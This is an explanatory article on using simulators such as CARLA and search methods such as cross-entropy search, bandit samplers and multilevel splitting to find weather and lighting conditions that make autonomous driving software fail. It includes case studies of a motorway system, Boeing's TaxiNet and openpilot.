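# Searching Simulated Weather and Lighting for Conditions That Make Autonomous Vehicles Fail

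## How weather becomes something a computer can search

An autonomous vehicle steers and brakes according to its sensor measurements, which rain, fog, darkness and low sun all degrade. Its makers want to know which weather makes it fail before it carries people in that weather. Waiting for the right storm on a real road is slow, and a failure there may hurt someone, so much of the work takes place in driving simulators. A simulator is a program that draws a road, its traffic and its sky, passes the resulting images and measurements to the driving software, and moves a virtual car as that software commands. Since about 2018, researchers have combined simulators with search algorithms, which choose the weather for the next simulated drive based on how badly earlier drives went. The driving software being tested is called the system under test. Most of the search methods treat it as a closed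 box that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands.

For this, academic researchers most often use CARLA, an open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Other simulators have fewer settings for a weather search to vary. According to a comparison of open-source simulators by Saoudi, Singh and Mahyar (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, Microsoft's AirSim offers only the time of day and PGDrive has no weather, while LG's SVL has rain, fog, cloud, wet roads and time of day.

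### Weather as a list of numbers

A CARLA user describes the weather by filling in a list of numbers and sending it to the simulator. Each number is a weather setting, and several together make a vector of settings. For version 0.9.10, CARLA's *Python API reference* gives these ten:

| Setting | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sun altitude | −90 to 90 degrees | Angle of the sun above the horizon; −90 is midnight, 90 is midday |
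| Sun azimuth | 0 to 360 degrees | Compass direction of the sun |
| Cloudiness | 0 to 100 | Clear sky to complete overcast |
| Precipitation | 0 to 100 | No rain to heavy rain |
| Precipitation deposits | 0 to 100 | Standing water, from no puddles to a road wholly under water |
| Wetness | 0 to 100 | How damp the road looks |
| Wind intensity | 0 to 100 | Slant of the rain, movement of leaves |
| Fog density | 0 to 100 | Thickness of the fog |
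| Fog distance | 0 metres upward | Where the fog begins |
| Fog falloff | 0 upward | How closely the fog hugs the ground |

CARLA also supplies fourteen weather presets, such as ClearNoon and HardRainSunset. All are set at noon or sunset and none has fog in its name, so a tester who runs only these misses most of the possible weather. CARLA's newer Unreal code has fourteen individual weather settings instead of ten, adding one for dust storms and three for how air scatters light.

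Most of the scales have no physical unit. A fog density of 50 does not correspond to any stated visibility in metres, and in monoDrive, another simulator, the same quantity runs from 0 to 0.05. A finding such as "this vehicle fails above fog density 60" therefore applies only to one simulator, and often only to one version of it.

The settings are also independent. Raising the rain in CARLA does not fill the puddles or wet the road, so heavy rain can fall from a cloudless sky onto dry asphalt. According to the documentation, users must script realistic combinations themselves. Otherwise, a search algorithm that looks only for failures may return weather that could not occur.

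Equal steps in a setting do not make equal changes in the picture, either. The clearest case is the sun's altitude, which CARLA converts into light using rules in *Weather.cpp*, a source file from 2026. Under an older rule, described in the file's comments, sunlight fell from 100,000 lux with the sun one degree above the horizon to 5 lux with the sun half a degree below it. The new rule spreads the fade from one degree above the horizon to ten degrees below, where a ten-thousandth of the light remains. Street lamps come on at 0.8 degrees. Nearly all the change in light at dusk therefore occurs within 11 of the scale's 180 degrees, and the update changed how it is distributed within that range. A failure found with the sun half a degree below the horizon under the old rule may not occur at the same setting under the new one.

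### What the settings change and what they leave alone

Weather affects both what a vehicle can sense and how it moves. Saoudi and colleagues rank cameras as the sensor that bad weather impairs most. Lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, loses range and quality in rain, snow and fog because water droplets scatter the pulses. Radar, which uses radio waves, largely keeps working. Water on the road also reduces the tyres' grip and lengthens the car's stopping distance.

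CARLA's weather settings reproduce only one of these routes. According to the documentation for version 0.9.10, they affect the ordinary colour camera but not the other sensors or the physics of vehicles. The manual of Scenic, a language for describing test scenes, repeats notes from CARLA's reference that cloud, rain and puddles change only the colour camera's image and that wind does not push the car. CARLA's camera can also imitate the bleeding of strong light into surrounding pixels, reflections of bright objects in the lens, and the automatic exposure that brightens a dark scene and dims a bright one. Having these effects does not mean that the images closely match what a real camera records in rain or glare.

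CARLA sets grip separately from weather, so a car brakes on a fully flooded road exactly as it does on a dry one unless the user also lowers the friction. Each wheel has a friction number that the user can change, as CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* describes. To make only one stretch of road slippery, the user can place an invisible box there, called a "friction trigger", that lowers the friction for any car inside it. CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* explains this method.

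Lidar, too, needs separate treatment. In CARLA's *Sensors reference*, which covers a later version, the strength of a returning laser pulse falls with distance according to

I / I₀ = e^(−a·d),

where d is the distance to the object in metres and a is the rate at which the air weakens the pulse. The tester sets a as a property of the sensor, and its default is 0.004. At that value a return from 50 metres keeps about 82% of its strength, which is just above the level (80%) below which CARLA starts to discard weak points at random. A tester who wants to imitate fog might raise a to 0.02. The same return then keeps 37% of its strength, and with the other defaults CARLA discards about 22% of such points for weakness. Moving the fog slider does none of this. The simulated radar has settings for its field of view, range and number of points, and none for weather, though since real radar tolerates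 rain and fog well, that omission costs less.

A search that varies only CARLA's weather settings can find only failures caused by changes in the camera image, such as a pedestrian the software misses in fog or a lane marking hidden by a puddle. It will miss skids and failures caused by heavy rain degrading the lidar. If testers give the driving software the true positions of other road users to test its planning alone, changing the weather has no effect on how the software drives, so the search can't find any weather-related failures. Simulated rain also overstates the advantage of a vehicle with both cameras and lidar over a camera-only one, because real rain would degrade the lidar too.

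Researchers do not always distinguish between these routes. In *EpiTESTER*, Lu, Ali and Yue (2023) argue that weather may matter more on fast roads than in towns, partly because it lengthens braking distances. But the only weather settings they vary in their CARLA tests are sun altitude and fog density, neither of which changes braking distance.

### The search problem

The problem itself takes few symbols. Call the vector of settings x. The tester fixes a route, a pattern of traffic and a starting point, sets the weather to x, and lets the system under test drive. This is a closed-loop test: the car's own actions change what its sensors see next, so a late swerve alters every later image. A formula then reduces the record of the drive to one number, the safety score f(x), with low values for danger. The drive counts as a failure when

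f(x) < γ,

where γ is a threshold that the tester chooses beforehand.

A common choice for f is the shortest time to collision during the drive, where time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed and course. A car closing at 10 metres per second on another 30 metres ahead has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Lu and colleagues use the smallest distance between the vehicle and any other object, and search for the x that minimizes it. Two of the ten entries in their x describe the weather, and the other eight place and move a pedestrian and another car. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses a weighted sum of the infractions in a drive, such as collisions, running red lights and leaving the road. Higher values are worse on this scale, so the search maximizes f instead of minimizing it.

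All three scores are graded, which makes a directed search possible. A result of only "crash" or "no crash" would give the algorithm no guidance until it happened to find a crash. A graded score lets it treat the weather in a drive that avoided a crash by half a second as more promising than the weather in one that avoided a crash by four seconds. Graded scores can also mislead. The smallest distance, for example, falls whenever a car creeps past a parked van, which is ordinary driving, so an algorithm that minimizes distance alone may return a set of close but harmless passes.

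Two more features of f have influenced the search methods researchers have tried. First, nobody can write f as an equation, so the only way to learn its value at some x is to run the drive. Second, f can be noisy. If the simulated traffic or the driving software behaves partly at random, two drives in identical weather may get different scores, so a single crash is weak evidence that the weather caused it.

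Testers pursue three goals with this set-up, and the goals call for different methods.

Falsification is the search for any x with f(x) < γ. One such x proves that the system breaks its specification, regardless of how often such weather occurs. A falsifier can therefore search greedily, concentrating on a bad region once it finds one.

A developer who wants to repair the system needs many different failures. A greedy search tends to find similar ones, such as a hundred crashes at dusk in thick fog, which may all have the same cause. To find different failures, the search needs a way to measure how much two vectors of settings differ, and it must sometimes leave a region that produces failures and try an unexplored one.

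Estimating how often the system fails requires a base distribution p(x), a model of how often each combination of conditions occurs in ordinary driving. Neither of the other goals needs one. The failure rate is the probability that f(x) < γ when x follows p, so it is undefined without p. If 80% of the tests that a search proposes end in a crash, that percentage is not the failure rate, because it would be the same whether such weather came every week or once in a century.

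### From a missed object to a crash

A perception error is a mistake the software makes about the vehicle's surroundings, such as missing a pedestrian, detecting one who does not exist, or placing a car ten metres from its true position. A system failure is something the vehicle does, such as hitting the pedestrian or leaving its lane. Perception errors often happen without causing a system failure. If a camera takes 20 pictures a second and the software misses a cyclist in one of them, a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres before the software detects the cyclist in the next picture. The car may also avoid a failure because another sensor detected the cyclist or because it was already slowing for a bend.

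Guo (2025), in *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, puts the relation between the two as a comparison of distances. Detection distance is how far away the software recognises an obstacle, and braking distance is how far the car travels before it stops. As long as braking distance is the shorter, the car can stop for whatever it detects. On a flat road, ignoring reaction time, the braking distance is

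d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take μ as 0.7 on a dry road. The car then needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 56 metres from 100 km/h.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle's software recognises a stationary car at 60 metres in clear air and at 30 metres in fog. The fog halves the detection distance, but at 50 km/h the vehicle still stops with 16 metres to spare, so a search that scores whole drives will not report a failure. At 100 km/h the same loss causes a collision. If the air is clear but the road is wet, so that μ drops to 0.4, the vehicle needs 98 metres to stop from 100 km/h and hits the car even though its perception is unimpaired. CARLA's rain setting alone would not reveal this crash, because it does not change μ.

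A tester who scores single images, for instance by counting missed objects, will find many more "failures" than one who scores whole drives, and the two methods can give different answers about which weather is worst. The same perception error can cause a crash when the controller drives fast but not when it drives cautiously. If a search finds that heavy rain is harmless, the cameras may work well in rain, or the car may just have been going slowly.

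### The cost of testing everything

Trying every combination of weather settings, rather than searching selectively, can take months. Five settings at ten levels each make 100,000 drives. On the longer of two routes, Ramakrishna and colleagues needed 325 minutes for 100 tests, or 3.25 minutes a drive. At that pace, the full set would take about 226 days for one road and one pattern of traffic. On their shorter route, where 100 tests took 140 minutes, it would take about 97 days.

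A company with a hundred machines could finish the 226 days of work for five settings in a little over two days, which is demanding but feasible. The approach becomes impractical as settings are added, because each new one tested at ten levels multiplies the work by ten. Covering all ten settings in CARLA 0.9.10 would take one machine about 62,000 years. New roads and new traffic multiply the work again, and an update to the driving software makes the old results doubtful.

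Even a complete grid has gaps. Ten evenly spaced levels of sun altitude from −90 to 90 degrees are 20 degrees apart, and five of them are night. None lies between −10 and 10 degrees, where dusk falls and the sun shines straight into a camera, so a tester could run all 100,000 drives without simulating a sunset.

Plain random sampling avoids the fixed gaps, but it measures rare events poorly. If the system fails in one drive out of 10,000, estimating that rate with a typical error of 10% takes about a million random drives. At 3.25 minutes each, those drives would take more than six years on one machine.

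### Learning methods that save drives

Three methods from statistics and machine learning recur in the attempts to do better.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Guo uses an agent to set the vehicle's speed, rewarding it for driving faster in safe conditions and penalizing it for collisions. A weather agent instead changes the weather settings, and its reward rises when the system under test does badly.

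Imitation learning uses examples instead of a reward. In driving, it usually means training a program to copy an expert's recorded steering. In a weather search, the examples are vectors of settings under which the system has already failed. The tester trains a model to reproduce these vectors, then draws new ones from it, hoping that they will also make the system fail. The model depends heavily on its examples because it has no direct way to learn about kinds of failure they don't include.

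Importance sampling serves the third goal, the failure rate. The tester draws settings from a distribution q that favours dangerous weather, and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x), its probability in ordinary driving divided by its probability in the test. With N drives the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the drives that failed.

If fog at sunset occurs in one ordinary drive out of 1,000 and the tester puts it into half of the tests, each failure there counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a failure. On average, the weighted sum gives the true failure rate under p, as long as q gives some probability to every kind of weather in which the system can fail. If q gives any of that weather zero probability, the estimate omits those failures with no sign that they are missing, and the system looks safer than it is.

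## 2018–2019: Cross-entropy search

A tester who chooses the importance-sampling distribution q by hand must already know which weather is dangerous. A bad choice gives high-variance estimates, as *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) notes. The cross-entropy method instead builds q from the scores of earlier drives. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher, developed it from an algorithm he published in 1997 for estimating rare-event probabilities, and soon adapted it to optimization. Researchers used it for both purposes in driving simulators in 2018 and 2019, and were still comparing it with reinforcement learning in 2026.

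### How the method works

De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, describe a loop. For weather it has six steps:

1. Draw N vectors of settings from the current distribution.
2. Simulate one drive for each vector and compute its safety score.
3. Rank the drives from most to least dangerous.
4. Keep the most dangerous fraction ρ, the "elite", and discard the rest.
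5. Refit the distribution to the elite.
6. Repeat from step 1 with the new distribution.

Refitting means choosing the distribution under which the elite settings would have been most likely. For one setting and a normal distribution, that comes down to a weighted mean and a weighted variance:

new mean μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

new variance σ² = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the elite drives only. The weights w depend on what the tester wants.

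To find the worst case, the tester sets every weight to 1. The score needed to enter the elite gets stricter each round, and the search stops when that score has not changed for several rounds. The search can start from almost any distribution. De Boer and colleagues observed that in many applications the distribution shrinks to a single point.

To estimate a failure probability, the tester starts from the base distribution p and weights each elite drive by the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is the distribution that produced the drive. The score needed to enter the elite gets stricter only until it reaches the failure threshold γ, after which the elite includes every failure, however mild. The tester then draws a fresh sample from the final q and computes the importance-sampling sum given earlier.

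The method is named after its measure of how far q is from the ideal. An ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under p. Every drive would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so a single drive would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this q without already knowing the failure rate. The refit therefore selects the member of a simple family, such as the normal distributions, that is closest to the ideal. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler distance, which de Boer and colleagues also call the cross-entropy.

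On small problems, cross-entropy search can need far fewer samples than plain random sampling. De Boer and colleagues estimated how often the shortest route through a network of five random-length links exceeds a given limit, which happens about 13 times in a million. Five rounds of 1,000 draws and a final sample of 100,000 gave a relative error of 3%. Plain random sampling needed 100 million draws to match that.

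Driving simulations are far slower than that network, so the number of drives per round matters. The tutorial suggests several draws for each parameter the refit estimates, and 5 to 10 for one class of problem. Ten weather settings, each with a mean and a deviation, have 20 parameters, so 5 to 10 draws for each would mean 100 to 200 drives per round. At the 3.25 minutes per drive that Ramakrishna and colleagues needed, one round takes 5 to 11 hours on one machine.

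### An invented example

Suppose a tester varies only the sun's altitude, and that the base distribution p is normal with a mean of 45 degrees and a standard deviation of 20. A drive counts as a failure if its shortest time to collision is below 1 second. All figures here are invented. The first ten drives come out as follows:

| Sun altitude (degrees) | Shortest time to collision (seconds) |
|---|---|
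| 70 | 4.1 |
| 62 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 3.8 |
| 48 | 3.0 |
| 41 | 2.9 |
| 35 | 2.6 |
| 28 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 |

With ρ at 0.3, the elite drives are those at 12, 5 and 20 degrees. These angles have a mean of 12.3 and a standard deviation of 6.1, so the search draws the next ten drives from a normal distribution with those values. In one round, the search has moved from the middle of the day to low sun. The weights make no difference yet because the first draws came from p, so every likelihood ratio is 1.

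The weights matter from the next round on. At 12.3 degrees, p has a density of 0.0052 and the new distribution has a density of 0.065. The weight is their ratio, 0.08, so a failure there counts as only 0.08 of a failure in the probability estimate. If all ten drives failed near that altitude, the estimate would be about 8%. A tester who wanted only the worst case would ignore the weights.

The correction can also produce a badly wrong estimate. The sun is at 30 degrees or higher in most ordinary drives, but in only about one in 500 drives from the new distribution. If one of these rare drives fails with the sun at 30 degrees, it counts as nearly 15 failures. In a sample of ten, it would push the estimated failure rate to almost 150%. A poorly fitting q causes this high variance, and the usual protection is a large final sample.

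### When there are two dangerous regions

Suppose the same car also fails at night on unlit roads, so that it crashes when the sun is between 0 and 15 degrees above the horizon or more than 35 degrees below it. The tester includes nights by starting from a wider base distribution, with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 40 degrees. The three worst drives of the first round are at 12 degrees (0.8 seconds), 5 degrees (0.9 seconds) and −40 degrees (0.95 seconds).

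A normal distribution has one peak, and the refit puts it at −7.7 degrees, with a standard deviation of 23 degrees. This is in the harmless gap between the two dangerous regions, so about half of the next drives fall in the gap and only 12% fall in the dangerous part of the night.

In a worst-case search, low-sun drives then fill the elite because they score slightly lower than the night drives. If the next three worst drives have the sun at 4, 9 and 14 degrees, the new distribution has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4.1. The dangerous nights now begin more than ten standard deviations from the mean, so the search will not draw one again. De Boer and colleagues recommend blending each refit with the previous distribution, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.9 on the refit. With a weight of 0.8 for both the mean and the standard deviation, the dangerous nights would still begin five standard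 deviations away.

Estimating a probability is less likely to miss a failure region, because mild failures stay in the elite once the entry score reaches γ. With enough drives, the refit stays wide and covers both regions, although the drives that fall in the gap between them are wasted. With few drives, it can lose one region by chance. In the example, a round of ten has a 29% probability of containing no dangerous night, and the refit after such a round would concentrate on low sun. The final estimate would then be about 15%, when the true failure rate under the base distribution is 28%. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because a normal distribution never reaches zero, but in practice the night failures never appear, and the spread of the results does not reveal the error. An alternative is multilevel splitting, which moves a population of test cases towards danger in stages and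 does not depend on fitting a single peak.

### The 2018 highway test

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used the method to estimate how often a complete driving system gets into danger on a motorway. They built their own simulator on the Unreal game engine and reproduced about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Each drive had six vehicles, one of them controlled by the system under test. They scored the safety of each drive by its shortest time to collision.

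The search varied each vehicle's starting position, angle and speed, and the behaviour of the five other drivers. It did not vary weather, though the paper mentions weather as something such a framework could vary. (The variable W in its equations is the vehicles' orientation.) O'Kelly and colleagues used imitation learning to model the other drivers, training several neural networks to copy human driving in US government recordings of motorway traffic. The differences among the networks gave them a distribution of driving styles. The search could then shift 404 of the numbers that define a network, within narrow limits meant to keep the driving human-like.

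They tested two systems, one that drove mainly by lidar and one that steered from rendered camera images. Simulations of the lidar system ran about 15 times faster. For that system, cross-entropy search ran for 100 rounds of 5,000 drives with an elite of 1%, and the resulting distribution produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous drives as random sampling. For the camera system, the search produced up to 18 times as many after only 20 rounds of 1,000 drives.

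Finding more dangerous drives does not by itself make the probability estimate better. For the lidar system, O'Kelly and colleagues also ran 1.3 million random drives as a reference. The table gives dangerous drives per million, with standard errors:

| Threshold (seconds) | 1.3 million random drives | 100,000 random drives | 100,000 cross-entropy drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
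| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

For the two rarest kinds of event, cross-entropy search roughly halves the standard error at equal sample size. At 0.20 seconds, it does not reduce the standard error. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate is about two and a half standard errors below the reference. This could be chance, or the learned distribution may rarely produce some of the dangerous cases.

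The comparison leaves out the drives used for learning. The lidar system needed 500,000 of these, five times the sample in the table. If all 600,000 drives had been random, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half the standard error from cross-entropy search. For a single evaluation of that system, random sampling would have been a better use of computing time. The balance shifts toward cross-entropy search if the tester can reuse the learned distribution or if the event is rarer.

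The evidence for cross-entropy search is stronger for the camera system. Learning took 20,000 drives and the final sample took 50,000. At the strictest threshold, 0.22 seconds, the estimate was 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 random drives. Another 20,000 random drives would have closed little of the difference in precision. At 0.25 seconds, though, random sampling was more precise. The cross-entropy estimate was lower at all four thresholds, and the paper gives no larger reference run for this system that could show which estimate was right.

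In the dangerous drives, the search had boxed in the system under test with other vehicles and made those behind it 20% faster. Many of these drives ended in sideswipes, partly because the researchers' score measured time to collision from the centre of the vehicle under test. The centre is closer to the vehicle's sides than to its ends, so a sideswipe scores as more dangerous than a rear-end crash. A search over weather would be just as exposed to such quirks in its score.

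The saving on the motorway was a few-fold at best, compared with a thousandfold in de Boer and colleagues' network. One likely reason is that the motorway problem had several hundred variables and the network had five. O'Kelly and colleagues left methods that cope better with many variables to future work. A weather search with ten settings is much closer in size to the network, though each draw still requires a drive. Estimating a failure rate would also require a base distribution for weather as well as for traffic.

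### VerifAI and Scenic

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a testing toolkit with cross-entropy search built in. The toolkit, from the University of California, Berkeley, connects to an existing simulator. The user defines the variables and their ranges, picks a "sampler" that proposes values, and supplies a monitor that turns each simulated run into a score. According to VerifAI's *Basic Usage*, a run counts as a violation when its score is below a threshold set by the user. VerifAI records the violations in a table, which the user can search for patterns.

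Some samplers, such as random sampling and the Halton sampler, don't use the scores. The Halton sampler spreads its values evenly over the range by a fixed rule. Active samplers use the scores to choose the next values to try. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists three: cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization. Dreossi and colleagues say that samplers without feedback suit testers who want varied failures, while active samplers are efficient at producing similar ones.

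In their own driving example, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search varied positions, orientations, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time, but not the weather. It found that the neural network missed the orange cones when the vehicle behind them was also orange, which made the car change lanes too late and crash.

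VerifAI users can describe the variables in Scenic, the language for test scenes mentioned earlier. A Scenic program specifies a scene but leaves some details random. For example, it might place one car on the centre line of a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run generates a different scene, and Scenic discards any that break the user's constraints. Testers can use these constraints to rule out the impossible weather that CARLA's independent settings allow.

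By default, a Scenic program samples from fixed distributions, which a search cannot adjust. To let VerifAI's samplers choose a variable's values instead, the user writes, for example, `VerifaiRange(5, 15)` instead of `Range(5, 15)`. Another line of code selects the cross-entropy sampler instead of the default Halton sampler. The user can also supply a starting distribution, such as one centred on low sun if experience suggests that failures are likely there.

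### Buckets instead of a bell curve

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler splits the range of each setting into equal buckets and keeps a probability for each bucket, as Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*. All values within a bucket are equally likely. Unlike a normal distribution, this distribution can have several peaks, so low sun and deep night can both keep a high probability.

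In de Boer and colleagues' standard update for discrete choices, the new probability of a bucket is the share of elite draws that fell in it. VerifAI's sampler instead gets feedback one simulation at a time, and its probabilities gradually concentrate on the values with the lowest scores. According to a comment in Scenic's code, a positive score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In VerifAI, a positive score usually means that the system met its specification. If both hold, barely meeting the specification has the same effect on the search as meeting it easily, and the sampler loses much of the benefit of a graded score.

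The width of the buckets limits how precisely the search can target dangerous conditions. If the user gives starting distributions for only some settings, Scenic divides each of the others into five buckets. For a sun altitude from −90 to 90 degrees, each bucket would be 36 degrees wide. The middle one, from −18 to 18 degrees, would include all of dusk as well as the low sun that shines into a camera. If a car failed only with the sun between 5 and 12 degrees, a sampler that had put all its probability on the correct bucket would still sample that range in only 19% of drives. Narrower buckets would make the search more precise, but it would need more drives to fill them.

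### An aircraft in morning cloud and afternoon sun

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's position from a camera on the wing, and a controller steers accordingly. Using the flight simulator X-Plane, the researchers searched over the time of day, six types of cloud, the amount of rain, and the plane's starting position and angle. Their Scenic program allowed rain only with types of cloud that can produce it.

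The plane had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in only 55% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9% it left the runway. These runs came from random sampling, not cross-entropy search, and failures were common enough that finding them didn't require a directed search.

The effect of cloud depended on the time of day. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and is sharpest without cloud. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. They also gave the controller the plane's true position instead of the network's estimate, and all the failures they retested disappeared, so the fault was in perception.

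Retraining the network on images from the same range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%, and it no longer depended on the hour or the clouds. Fremont and colleagues used the cross-entropy sampler separately, to learn a distribution concentrated on the failures that could provide more training images.

### One setting at a time

TaxiNet's combination of hour and cloud is hard for VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler to handle. Scenic's code gives the sampler a separate list of bucket probabilities for each setting, so it draws the hour independently of the cloud.

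Separate lists of probabilities for time of day and cloud cover cannot capture failures that depend on the combination of the two. In a simplified case with only mornings and afternoons, and only clear and cloudy skies, the aircraft might fail only on cloudy mornings and clear afternoons, equally often. Half of the failures would then occur in the morning and half under cloud, so both lists would be even, and the sampler would keep drawing all four combinations equally often, as random sampling would. A joint list with one probability for each combination would put 50% on each of the two dangerous ones. O'Kelly and colleagues' distribution has the same limitation because they also drew the starting positions, angles and speeds of vehicles separately.

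A single dangerous combination, such as heavy rain in darkness, is less of a problem for separate lists. Every failure raises the probabilities of both heavy rain and darkness, so the lists can converge on the pair. They may take a long time to start, however, because a sampler that ignores positive scores cannot update its probabilities until a drive fails. If rain and sun have ten buckets each and only one pair of buckets is dangerous, about one drive in 100 fails at first. If the danger also depends on a third setting with ten buckets, about one in 1,000 does.

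Viswanadha and colleagues addressed a different fault, the tendency to keep returning to buckets that have already produced failures. Their replacement, the multi-armed bandit sampler, takes its name from a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each bucket j it computes

Qⱼ = μⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ),

where μⱼ is the share of drives in the bucket that failed, Tⱼ is the number of drives there so far and t is the total number of drives. It then draws from the bucket with the highest Q. The second term is large for buckets that the search has neglected.

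For example, after 100 drives, one bucket might have had 40 drives, half of them failures, giving it a Q of 0.98. Another might have had 4 drives and no failures, giving it a Q of 1.52, so the sampler would try it next. After about six more drives there without a failure, its Q would drop below that of the first bucket. The sampler would therefore retry dangerous night conditions that an early round happened to miss.

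Viswanadha and colleagues compared the samplers in CARLA on seven traffic scenarios from a US government list of situations that lead to crashes. Each run lasted 30 minutes and used five simulators in parallel. A drive failed if the centres of two vehicles came within 5 metres of each other. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy search but spread them more widely, and it found more than the Halton sampler. In a separate test with five other vehicles, the researchers gave cross-entropy search the single goal of violating the safe distance to all five in the same drive, and it found no such case. The bandit sampler, which could build up from one violation to the next in order of priority, violated the safe distance to all five.

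The bandit sampler still scores the buckets of each setting separately, so it would also handle combinations such as cloudy mornings and clear afternoons poorly. Viswanadha and colleagues suggested measuring how the variables vary together to decide which ones a sampler should treat jointly, but left this for later work.

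## 2019: A commercial driver-assistance system tested in sun and rain

The 2018 motorway study varied the traffic but not the weather. Justin Norden and two of that study's researchers, Matthew O'Kelly and Aman Sinha, varied both at once in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019). They connected CARLA to openpilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma AI that people already had in their cars. They called this the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system.

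Openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes on highways, but the driver must keep watching the road. It runs on a dashboard device with a camera and a processor. Neural networks estimate where the lanes and other vehicles are, a planner computes a trajectory from those estimates, and a controller follows it. At the time, more than 4,500 vehicles had openpilot, and they had driven over 10 million miles. Norden and colleagues knew of no rigorous published figures on its safety.

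### The simulated drives

Each drive put six vehicles on a stretch of highway about 1 km long, with a bend to the right between two straights. Openpilot controlled one of them. A drive lasted at most ten seconds, long enough to cover about 200 metres. These are the distributions from which the study drew its conditions:

| Quantity | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Sun altitude | 0 to 90 degrees, all values equally likely |
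| Cloudiness | 0 to 30 in half of the drives, 60 to 100 in the other half, with the middle of each range most likely |
| Rain | Equal to cloudiness if that is 70 or more, otherwise none |
| Water on the road | 0 to 50, all values equally likely |
| Starting position along the road | 200 to 700 metres from its start, most often near 450 |
| Starting position across the lane | Within 25 cm of the centre |
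| Starting speed | 15 to 25 metres per second, most often near 20 |
| Behaviour of the other five drivers | 404 numbers in a neural network trained to imitate human drivers |

Each drive therefore depends on 426 random numbers: 404 for the other drivers' behaviour, 18 for the positions and speeds, and 4 for the weather, including 2 for cloudiness.

Rain depends on cloudiness, so it never falls from a clear sky, which CARLA's independent settings would allow. In other respects the weather is unlike any real climate. By these formulas it rains in 42% of drives, always at 70 or more on CARLA's scale of 100, so light rain never occurs. In 18% of drives the sun is higher than about 73 degrees, the highest it ever gets at 40 degrees north. The search didn't include night, fog or the sun's compass direction. Norden and colleagues based the other drivers' behaviour on recordings of real traffic,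 but they cite no weather records.

The researchers also had to modify openpilot, which had never run in a simulator. Their version takes images from the simulator instead of a camera and uses the simulator's clock. Openpilot's parts normally run in parallel and exchange messages in an order that can vary, so the researchers made the control parts run in a fixed order. This makes a drive easier to repeat and its safety score less noisy. To save computing time, they had the simulator handle the last step, following the planned trajectory. The test therefore covers openpilot's perception and planning but not its low-level controller.

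The safety score is the shortest time to collision with any of the other five vehicles. The 2018 study measured this from the centre of the car under test, which exaggerated the danger of sideswipes. The 2019 study instead measures when the outlines of two vehicles would touch. A drive counts as a failure if the score falls below 0.1 seconds, so failures include some very near misses as well as crashes. A drive doesn't count as a failure if openpilot loses the lane in heavy rain and leaves an empty road, because the score only covers collisions with other vehicles.

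### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Norden and colleagues searched with adaptive multilevel splitting. This method breaks one very small probability into a series of larger ones that are easier to estimate. It works as follows:

1. Draw N vectors of settings from the base distribution and simulate a drive for each.
2. Rank the drives by safety score. Set a level L at the score that separates the safest fraction δ from the rest, but never set it below the failure threshold γ.
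3. Record the share of drives that scored below L.
4. Discard the safest drives and replace each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
5. Change the settings of each copy slightly at random and simulate the new drive. Accept the change only if the score is still below L, and accept changes towards unlikely settings less often. Do this several times for each copy.
6. Repeat from step 2 until L reaches γ.

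The estimate of the failure rate is the product of the recorded shares:

P(f < γ) = P(f < L₁) · P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) · … · P(f < γ | f < L_K−1)

The vertical bar means "given that", and K is the number of levels. If each round discards half of the drives, every factor is about one half, so no single round requires estimating a small probability. Thirteen rounds then reach a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and fourteen reach about 1 in 16,000.

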